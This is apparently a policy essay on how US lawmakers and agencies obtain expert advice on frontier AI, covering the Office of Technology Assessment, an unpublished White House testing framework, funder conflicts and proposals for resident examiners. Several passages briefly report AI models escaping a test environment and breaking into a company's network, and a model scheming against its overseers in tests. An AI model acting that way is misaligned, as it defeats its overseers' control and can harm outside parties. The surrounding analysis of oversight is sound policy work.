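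The labs also employ lobbyists. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. Registered lobbyists disclose whom they work for and which bills they work on, but a lab researcher who briefs a committee twice a year generally doesn't have to register. The law exempts people whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client. The researcher may be the best-informed person the committee meets all year, but her employer has a stake in the outcome.

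### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created its own advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 because members were voting on technologies such as supersonic aircraft with little advice except from the agencies and companies promoting them. By the time it closed, the OTA had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million.

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Committee chairs proposed most of the studies, often with the support of the committee's senior member from the other party, and the board decided which ones to start. Staff and contractors then spent a year or two on each study. The office assembled an advisory panel for each one, made up of outside experts and people with opposing interests in the result. The panel criticized the work but did not have to agree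 with it, and other outsiders reviewed the draft. The board then voted on whether to release the report, without endorsing its findings. Reports usually set out several policy options and their likely consequences instead of recommending one.

This procedure could produce unwelcome answers about secret programs. In 1984 the office published a paper by Ash Carter, then a young physicist, on President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against Soviet missiles. Carter, who later opened the Defense Innovation Unit as secretary of defense, had access to classified information and concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was too remote to guide policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office asked outside experts to check it and stood by it.

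Some studies clearly influenced legislation. A 1983 review found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and lawmakers drew on it five years later when they barred most private employers from doing so. It's harder to say how many of the office's roughly 750 reports had that effect.

The new Republican majority closed the office in 1995. Republican leaders had promised to cut Congress's own spending before cutting anyone else's, and the office was small and had few defenders among voters. Critics also complained that it duplicated the work of other bodies and that its reports often arrived after the vote. Some conservatives had distrusted it since the missile defense paper. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led a failed attempt to save it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it, but the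 House voted down a proposal to do so in 2018 by 217 to 195.

GAO has taken over part of the job. It began technology assessments as an experiment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The team takes requests from committees, publishes two-page primers and long studies, and can use GAO's right to see agency records. That right is weaker in practice at the intelligence agencies, which have often resisted GAO's requests, and it does not cover a lab's unpublished tests.

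A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would suit some questions about frontier AI better than others. A two-year study of a particular model would be out of date when it appeared, because users would already have replaced the model. A panel that included both labs and their critics would be well suited to questions that change more slowly, such as who may order a lab to withdraw a model. OTA's closure is also a warning for anyone who wants to place a body inside Congress to explain the technology to members. A board balanced between the parties gave the office legitimacy, but a single change of majority was enough to close it.

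### The secret testing framework

Advisers cannot explain the White House's voluntary testing framework to lawmakers who do not have it. The framework was completed by August 1, 2026, but remains unpublished. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while policymakers were still waiting to see the result. Executive Order 14409 classified the cyber tests but not the framework. A White House official said that the lack of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

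On August 4, officials went through the framework's text with selected companies. They did not allow anyone to scan or photograph it, so even those companies had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models the framework covered. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that firms that had not been shown the text might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

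On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Their main complaint concerned the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. They argued that the administration had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used this power because Congress had delegated it. They asked nine questions, including who makes the decisions, how a company can appeal, whether outside experts can help with the tests, and how officials record the changes they ask a lab to make. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

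The complaints then spread beyond Democrats. On September 9, 28 groups, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In the letter, released by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, they accepted that he might need to withhold parts of it but argued that policymakers needed "full access" because Congress was considering its own rules for frontier AI. A month later, the framework was still unpublished, and two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it, according to Gold (2026).

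Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as growing authoritarianism in American government, requested the framework on August 7. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with exceptions. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It also asked for the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

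Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) illustrates why this mattered to Congress. Gold Eagle relies on the safe harbor in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was due to expire on September 30. An administration official had said that without the safe harbor the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The House had voted to extend it for ten years, and the Senate only until December 11. Members were deciding how long to protect companies that shared information through Gold Eagle, while the public, at least, did not know which companies took part or on what terms.

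The government agreed in September to produce records, but on October 30 it refused to release any of the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, records that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations. The classification exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or classified only part of it, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not separate out any part for release.

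As of early December, there was no public sign that Congress had received the framework. The leaders of the intelligence committees may have seen it in private, as sometimes happens with sensitive programs. The October refusal would not prevent that, because the Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Committees can also subpoena documents, but a subpoena normally requires the chair's approval or a majority vote, and the senators who complained in August were in the minority. A gentler option is for appropriators to withhold some of an office's money until the document arrives.

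Some secrecy is justified because the framework is supposed to cover how the government protects unreleased models, and those details could help someone steal the models. That is a reason to withhold some passages from the public, but a weak reason to withhold all seven pages from a committee that already handles the NSA's secrets.

A translation institution could not have obtained the text either, unless a lab described it from memory, but it could have told lawmakers what to look for. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents before a model's release, which came to light only when Axios learned of it through a leak in September. That information would have been useful in August to a staffer drafting a law on incident reporting.

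### Briefings, courses and exercises

Closed briefings are the easiest remedy, and the Senate has tried them on a large scale. The Senate AI Working Group organized three educational briefings in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. The group concluded that interest was broad and bipartisan. It held nine forums that fall and published a policy roadmap in May 2024, but left the legislation to the committees. Few major AI laws followed outside the annual defense act, whose committees had their own staff and a yearly deadline. The briefings may have improved some of the act's AI provisions, but nobody has shown that they did.

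People can also speak frankly in a closed briefing, but their claims are hard to check. If a lab tells a committee that its safeguards work, no rival or independent tester is there to object. The Frontier Security Institute's plan for meetings on neutral ground could help if the institute invited the lab along with a rival or tester and asked them the same questions.

The institute's planned week-long certificate with George Mason University is better suited to staff than to members, who rarely have a free week. Its value would depend on whether staffers asked better questions afterward. A staffer who had worked through the screening example, for instance, would respond to a claim of "95 percent accurate" by asking how rare the important reports were. The institute has not announced a first class, so there are no results yet. The course would also need permanent funding because new staff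 would keep replacing those it had trained.

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop game for House members about a conflict between China and Taiwan. The members had to decide how to respond to simulated AI-aided Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Players who have to choose between restoring a port's power and keeping a military network running quickly learn which facts they lack. Nobody has publicly traced a bill or vote to the game.

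An earlier game has a better record. In April 2023, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party simulated an invasion of Taiwan with CNAS. About five weeks later, citing the game, it adopted ten recommendations on Taiwan's defense, including larger stocks of long-range missiles. The committee's chairman had been calling for much the same measures for years, so the game probably did more to help him persuade colleagues than to change his own mind.

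The strongest evidence comes from a different subject, child maltreatment. Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to receive help from researchers on that subject or to go without. They reported in 2021 that the offices that received help later introduced more bills that referred to research evidence. Random assignment makes it likely that the help caused the difference. But the study measured the wording of bills, not whether Congress made better decisions. Frontier AI also differs from child maltreatment in that it involves secret information and businesses worth billions.

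### When education becomes advocacy

When teaching policymakers changes their decisions, the funders of that teaching gain influence over those decisions. The best-known dispute concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows with technical expertise in Congress and federal agencies. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, also a major donor to CAIS. Critics told him that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms and toward speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that could favor established labs. Horizon says that its funders have no role in choosing or placing fellows, who take direction from the offices where they work.

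Two months later, Bordelon described a similar arrangement with different donors. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The association replied that the companies had no say in selecting them. Bordelon documented who paid in both cases, but did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor. A funder is more likely to influence which problems an office notices, by backing only people worried about catastrophe or only people comfortable with industry. This influence requires no instructions and would be hard to detect.

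In 2024 the separate lobbying arm of CAIS co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. Opponents pointed out that CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might gain business from such a law. Hendrycks gave up his stake, saying he wanted to remove any doubt about his motives. The governor vetoed the bill.

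The institute's slogan, "Translation, not lobbying", gives less protection against bias than it seems to. Under the tax rules for charities, a study that presents the facts fully and fairly doesn't count as lobbying even if it takes a side on a bill, provided it doesn't urge readers to act. A course could comply with the law and still leave every student with the same opinion. Exercises have this problem too, since a game that opens with a Chinese attack leads players to discuss how to respond rather than how likely the attack is. CSIS publishes a list of its donors, which include defense contractors and Taiwan's government.

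Disclosure helps, but a busy staffer is unlikely to look up who paid for a lecture. OTA's advisory panels offer a better safeguard, and a private institute could copy them cheaply. Before teaching a course on frontier models, it could ask a lab, a critic of the labs and a skeptic about catastrophic risk to review the syllabus, and publish their objections with it.

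## The case for and against intermediaries

A panel of critics could keep a private institute's courses unbiased. Whether the US government needs such an institute depends on what it could do that labs, agencies and Congress can't do themselves.

### What an outsider could add

Pooling rival labs' test results is the clearest example of how an intermediary could help. Suppose five labs each try the same attack on their own model 60 times, and it never works. Each lab can then be 95 percent confident only that the attack succeeds less than about 5 percent of the time. An intermediary that held all 300 results could lower that limit to about 1 percent, provided the models were similar enough to treat as one. If the attack did work on one model, the intermediary could tell the other four labs to test theirs again. A lab that would not send such results to a competitor might send them to an intermediary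 that sells no models and will not name the source.

An outside body could also keep its staff when a president leaves office. The Commerce Department's testing office has had three names in three years, and the White House removed one of its directors after four days. The Frontier Security Institute describes its work as "built to last past whichever administration is in power". That is hard to guarantee, because a nonprofit can lose its funder as suddenly as a government office can lose the president's support.

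People with no stake in a project are also freer to deliver bad news. A program manager who has spent two years on a model will rarely tell a general that it doesn't work. The political scientist David Guston uses the term "boundary organization" for a body that answers to both scientists and policymakers. In principle, answering to both keeps it honest, because it would lose the respect of one side if it flattered the other.

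The June shutdown of two Anthropic models is the best argument for building trust in advance. The order came roughly a day after Amazon's chief executive reported the jailbreak. That is too little time to negotiate a confidentiality agreement, arrange access to a model and agree on what counts as a serious failure. A body that had settled these things months earlier could have spent the evening trying to reproduce the jailbreak. But the commerce secretary could have ignored a nonprofit, and it would be harder to ignore the statutory agency that Rasser wants.

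### Why existing institutions might not be enough

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) makes the fullest argument that no existing institution fills the gap. Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the main thing missing is a set of concepts.

In the late 1940s, American officials had no good way to reason about nuclear weapons. Over about fifteen years, researchers at RAND and elsewhere gave them ideas such as second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wallsten sees nothing comparable for AI. He counts at least four meanings of "AI safety" alone, so a Pentagon strategist and a lab researcher can use the phrase in the same meeting to mean different problems.

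Wallsten then finds a weakness in each kind of institution that might supply the missing ideas. New government offices are politically fragile, and old ones acquire interests of their own. Universities have their own priorities, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the institute was influential and still had money. Company-funded bodies drift toward consensus, and he calls one of them, the Partnership on AI, "a very well-funded conversation". A center that relies on one philanthropist can fail when that philanthropist loses interest. He adds that institutions tend to do whatever they can count, so testing offices test models whether or not the problem most needs testing.

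Wallsten overstates some of this, describing the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute as "dismantled and repurposed" when the office still tests leading labs' models under its new name. But the weaknesses he lists are real, and his remedy is meant to address them. He proposes about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and an endowment that the donor cannot take back. At a payout of 4 to 5 percent a year, the endowment would need to be $240 million to $300 million to cover that budget. A gift of that size has a precedent in the $280 million trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

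Wallsten's argument supports the Frontier Security Institute less than it might seem to. The institute has a single funder and is based in Washington, whereas he wants his scholars to work away from political capitals. He also distrusts translation, writing that when a communications team simplifies researchers' work, it "almost invariably strips out the nuance and caveats". He would hire a senior editor to improve the research papers themselves, so that a policy adviser could read them directly.

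A program office choosing a cutoff for a screening model needs error rates from a lab more than it needs the good prose that would suit an essay on deterrence. The scholars in Wallsten's proposed institution could not supply those rates, because he deliberately gives them no access to models or company data. His argument for a new institution therefore mostly supports a different kind from the one he proposes.

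### Objections and replies

Labs and agencies already deal with each other directly, and sometimes they do it well. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they went to the NSA, and an intermediary would only have added more people who could leak the secret. But few offices have the NSA's expertise. A small program office has no staff of mathematicians, and its contact at a lab may well work in sales. The existence of direct contact is therefore a good argument against having an intermediary translate between labs and the NSA, but a much weaker one for other offices.

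A meeting between a lab and its customer also has a built-in bias, because both may want the project to go ahead and nobody there has the job of pointing out that the test was too small.

Another objection is that this work belongs to a public office. Congress can give an office the power to demand a model, and criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. Public offices are also subject to records laws and government audits in ways that a private charity is not. IAPS proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up an exchange in which model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, even though its members would be companies.

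At present, however, American testers lack the powers that would justify this preference. Britain has the same problem, even though its testing institute started with £100 million and excellent staff. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. Public disclosure has also been disappointing, since the US government withheld all 30 records on its testing framework.

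These are reasons to strengthen the public office, but they offer little support for a private one. A nonprofit cannot force a developer to provide a model either, and no records law would show the public what it had told the Pentagon. Its real advantage is limited to being able to criticize the administration's own use of AI without White House permission.

A translator also depends on access that either side can withdraw. Suppose it learns that a lab's model fails one mission test in five. Publishing the figure would help an agency that is about to buy the model, but the lab might withhold its results next time. The translator could instead write that the model "showed some limitations", which would be true and upset nobody. After a few years of such choices, its reports could be accurate but too vague to warn agencies about problems.

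The usual reply, that pressure from the two sides balances out, holds when they want different things, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. But when a lab wants a sale and a program office wants to show progress, both will welcome favorable results. A better protection is to settle access and publication rights by contract before anyone knows the results. By promising validation that labs "can stand behind," the institute gives them a reason to expect agreeable findings.

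A single intermediary can mislead officials even if it flatters nobody, because it chooses what they hear. For example, German intelligence handled an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball and restricted American access to him, so the Americans relied on about 100 secondhand reports. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the United Nations with an account of mobile germ-weapons laboratories, which Curveball had made up. The Germans doubted Curveball, but Powell later complained that nobody had told him.

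Similarly, an official who reads one anonymous synthesis of several labs' findings could not question the labs, and might not know whether three of them had reported a danger or only one. The translator could at least state the number of labs, the kind of access and the size of each test, and let a cleared official inspect the originals.

Having more than one intermediary would also help. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on outside testing, asks labs to admit several evaluating organizations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed it. Using several evaluators costs more, and a busy official can pick the conclusion she likes best, but she would at least know that the evaluators disagreed.

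### Critics of faster adoption

The objections so far are about who should help agencies use frontier models, not whether agencies should use them at all. Some critics of military AI argue that they should not.

The privacy group EPIC objects that NSPM-11 dropped the Biden administration's limits on AI without replacing them with a comparable framework. It also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. Expert reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging source of present harm.

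Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that labs and AI safety organizations were replacing the strict, long-established safety methods of defense engineering with vaguer ideas of their own. In their view, this makes it easier to field systems that the older standards would have kept out. West has also warned repeatedly that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If they are right, a translator that brings labs' concepts into the Pentagon could lower safety standards while appearing to educate people.

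Supporters can reply that the Pentagon has already chosen to use generative AI. More than a million people there have used it, and someone has to tell them when it fails. They can argue that an intermediary who persuaded one targeting office to stop relying on a faulty model would do more good than a report asking the whole department to slow its adoption of AI.

That reply works well for unreliable systems but badly for surveillance, because a more accurate model can be used to watch more people, and better translation could make the harm worse. The institute also has a view on adoption. When the Center for AI Safety announced it, its executive director, Ike Harris, warned that the national security enterprise "risks falling behind". People with that worry will probably find it easier to explain how to use a model than to advise against using it. If they publicly recommended against using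 a model for a particular mission, that would be good evidence that they can do both.

### Four tests of independence

Almost every body in this field calls itself independent. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says independence requires that labs not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds, and that the evaluator have full editorial control. These conditions limit the influence of labs, but an intermediary that translates between labs and agencies also needs protection from agencies and donors. It therefore makes sense to ask who funds it, who can block publication, whether its staff move to and from vendors, and whether its partners sell to the agencies it advises.

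The Frontier Security Institute is fairly free of financial conflicts of interest, since CAIS, the charity behind it, doesn't sell AI models. But CAIS received over 90 percent of its funding through one donor, Open Philanthropy, in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI*, though that share may have changed since.

The plans leave a lot open about publication and staff. Frontier Security Institute's *Leadership built for this mission*, a page of the draft site, promises independent editorial standards and a review of everything that fellows publish under the institute's name. It does not explain who would decide if the institute and CAIS disagreed, or whether a lab could see a draft and ask for changes. It also states that fellows typically have their main jobs elsewhere, including at labs and defense contractors, and may work on testing and "acquisition support".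 A fellow could therefore work for a contractor while advising one of its customers. The institute should publish a rule on this before it appoints anyone from a frontier lab.

The closest ties to vendors are through the parent organization, CAIS. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that he later became an adviser to Scale AI for $12 a year. An undated profile, MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, lists both roles. Hendrycks also worked with Scale on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. CAIS's president, Devin Kim, previously worked for both xAI and Scale.

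The pay is too small to influence anyone. Friendships and shared projects might matter more, and the institute's draft plan named Scale as its testing partner. Scale has customers on both sides and is partly owned by a lab, so it would struggle to meet the forum's conditions. CAIS has campaigned against Anthropic. An officer choosing between xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude should know all this before reading any comparison the institute makes of them. None of this shows that anyone has slanted a finding, and the institute has not yet published a comparison.

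The other kinds of body have their own problems.

| Test | Frontier Security Institute | CAISI | An FFRDC | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | CAIS, a charity | Congress, plus a federal loan | Mainly its government sponsor | Member companies |
| Who can block publication? | Its own editors; the role of CAIS is unclear | The administration | Often the sponsor | Probably its members |
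| Do staff move to and from vendors? | Fellows may hold jobs with vendors | Yes, within federal ethics rules | Yes, though the center limits outside work | Members' own staff contribute |
| Do partners sell to the same agencies? | Scale AI does | The labs it tests do | Its operator may have other government work | Most members do |

Moving the work into government would not remove the connection to Scale. Fortune noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is a former managing director of Scale. Federal ethics rules can require an official to sell shares or stay out of a decision, but they don't end his relationships with former colleagues.

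Research centers can also share donors with the bodies they are supposed to balance. RAND, which runs several FFRDCs, used gifts from Open Philanthropy and other supporters to produce *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). The report discloses this funding at the front, states that donors had no influence on the findings, and names its two peer reviewers. Other bodies could easily do the same.

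The labs' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, has moved slightly in the wrong direction by taking over a fund meant to support independent research. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million, financed jointly by labs and philanthropies. The Meridian Institute administered it at first, but announced its own closure in June 2025, and the forum has managed the money directly since then.

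Each of the four intermediaries fails at least one test, but they don't all fail the same ones. For an important decision, an agency could ask two of them, perhaps CAISI and an FFRDC, the same question and examine any differences between their answers.

### Examiners inside the labs

An intermediary has to ask for information. Supporters of binding oversight would give outsiders a legal right to it.

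*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, has three parts. Federal agencies and national laboratories would rank models on a common hazard scale, much as the Energy Department ranks nuclear facilities, and would set safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading labs with full access to models and buildings. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to disclose known risks and the limits of their tests, and could face civil liability if they knowingly hid serious dangers. The proposal is unsigned, so its political support is hard to judge.

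Its comparison with the Pentagon is a good one. The Defense Contract Management Agency already stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. Program offices that buy AI would gain a right to much of the information that a translator would have to persuade labs to share.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* uses a fictional lab, Unicorn AI, to show how resident examiners might work. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works there permanently, like the supervisors the Federal Reserve places in large banks. They eventually know the lab well enough to notice when a test that used to take six weeks is finished in two, and to ask why.

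A separate federal team normally has 30 days to test each new model, without its safeguards, before the lab uses it even internally. In the story, the team gets further with cyberattacks than the lab's own testers did, far enough to cross a danger threshold in the lab's published safety rules. The examiners send a formal letter, and the lab has seven days to propose a remedy. In the meantime, the lab pauses its internal use of the model, as its own rules require.

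The story by the plan's supporters ends well, as one would expect, but its details show how many staff the plan would need. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the scheme. If each company had a team of 10 to 12 resident examiners, the government would need 120 to 144, about as many people as the Office of Technology Assessment employed. It would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that CAISI already struggles to hire from.

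Resident examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank correct its problems quickly enough. Examiners at a lab would face a similar difficulty, and at first they would probably understand the business less well than bank supervisors understand lending.

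GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Labs have begun to accept some outside evaluation voluntarily. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, they will also have more influence over them than they would over a federal examiner.

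Several proposals in Congress would add legal requirements. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed private verification body and would enforce separate reporting duties with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

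Two essays in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, give legal and strategic reasons for going further. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) links the case for independent oversight to models that broke out of their test environments, and says advanced AI has become a strategic national asset. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain how labs develop and release models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is only partly true so far, since Brundage and colleagues judged in January that only limited audits were clearly achievable.

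Mitch and colleagues offer the most useful comparison of the options. They studied seven compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then outlined four ways to get labs to protect their models from theft and misuse.

| Approach | Labs covered | Expected security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards under a new law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
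| Authorization for federal use | Those that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation and voluntary cooperation | Volunteers | Low | Low |

A translation institution belongs in the last row. Mitch and colleagues think voluntary cooperation could still help in particular areas, such as sharing intelligence and vetting staff. Their ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and they do not say which approach is best overall. They think strict rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but that there is a stronger case for a lighter approach if the risk is thought to be milder.

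The option in the second row may be the most practical for national security. The White House budget office could start it through purchasing policy without waiting for Congress. But it would not cover labs that did not want government business or that the government refused to buy from.

Translation would still be necessary under binding rules, because an examiner can confirm that a lab protects its model weights without learning whether the model reads a particular dialect well. CAIS's network supports both binding rules and translation. In September, CAIS's lobbying arm signed a letter to the Senate, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that called for mandatory independent audits. A lab that opposes such audits may hesitate to share its findings with an institute in the same network.

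### What would change people's minds

Supporters of intermediaries believe that labs have important findings they would share only with a trusted outsider. The labs' disclosures about cryptography are evidence against this. The new auditors could provide better evidence by publishing how many serious problems they found that the labs had not already reported to the government. If that number were near zero, a clearinghouse would have little to collect.

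People also disagree about whether a lab would keep cooperating after bad publicity. In one encouraging case, OpenAI kept working with Apollo Research, a British testing group, after Apollo reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes schemed against its overseers in tests. But several companies' models behaved in similar ways, so the finding did not put OpenAI at much of a disadvantage. A report that led one lab to lose a Pentagon contract would be a much harder test.

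Whether officials would use the information is easier to study. An institute could brief 20 of 40 similar program offices, chosen at random, and check a year later how many in each group had asked a lab for error rates or changed a contract because of them. A trial this small would detect only a large difference, but it would still be better evidence than a list of briefings given. The Anthropic dispute suggests that whether officials use the information may depend on their rank, since the Pentagon's own testers knew things about Claude that never affected the decision made by senior officials.

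The case for a private body also depends on what Congress does. If Congress gives a public office the power to obtain models and enough money to test them, the private body could concentrate on training and on advising small offices. If the bills stall, agencies without good contacts may have to choose between an imperfect intermediary and the labs' sales teams.

The dispute over faster adoption is partly about facts and partly about values. Comparing wrong targets, false alarms and civilian deaths in operations with and without AI would show whether frontier models make military operations more or less careful. The Pentagon holds most of the records needed and could let an FFRDC study them in secret and publish the totals. Such a study would not persuade people who object to mass surveillance even when it works.
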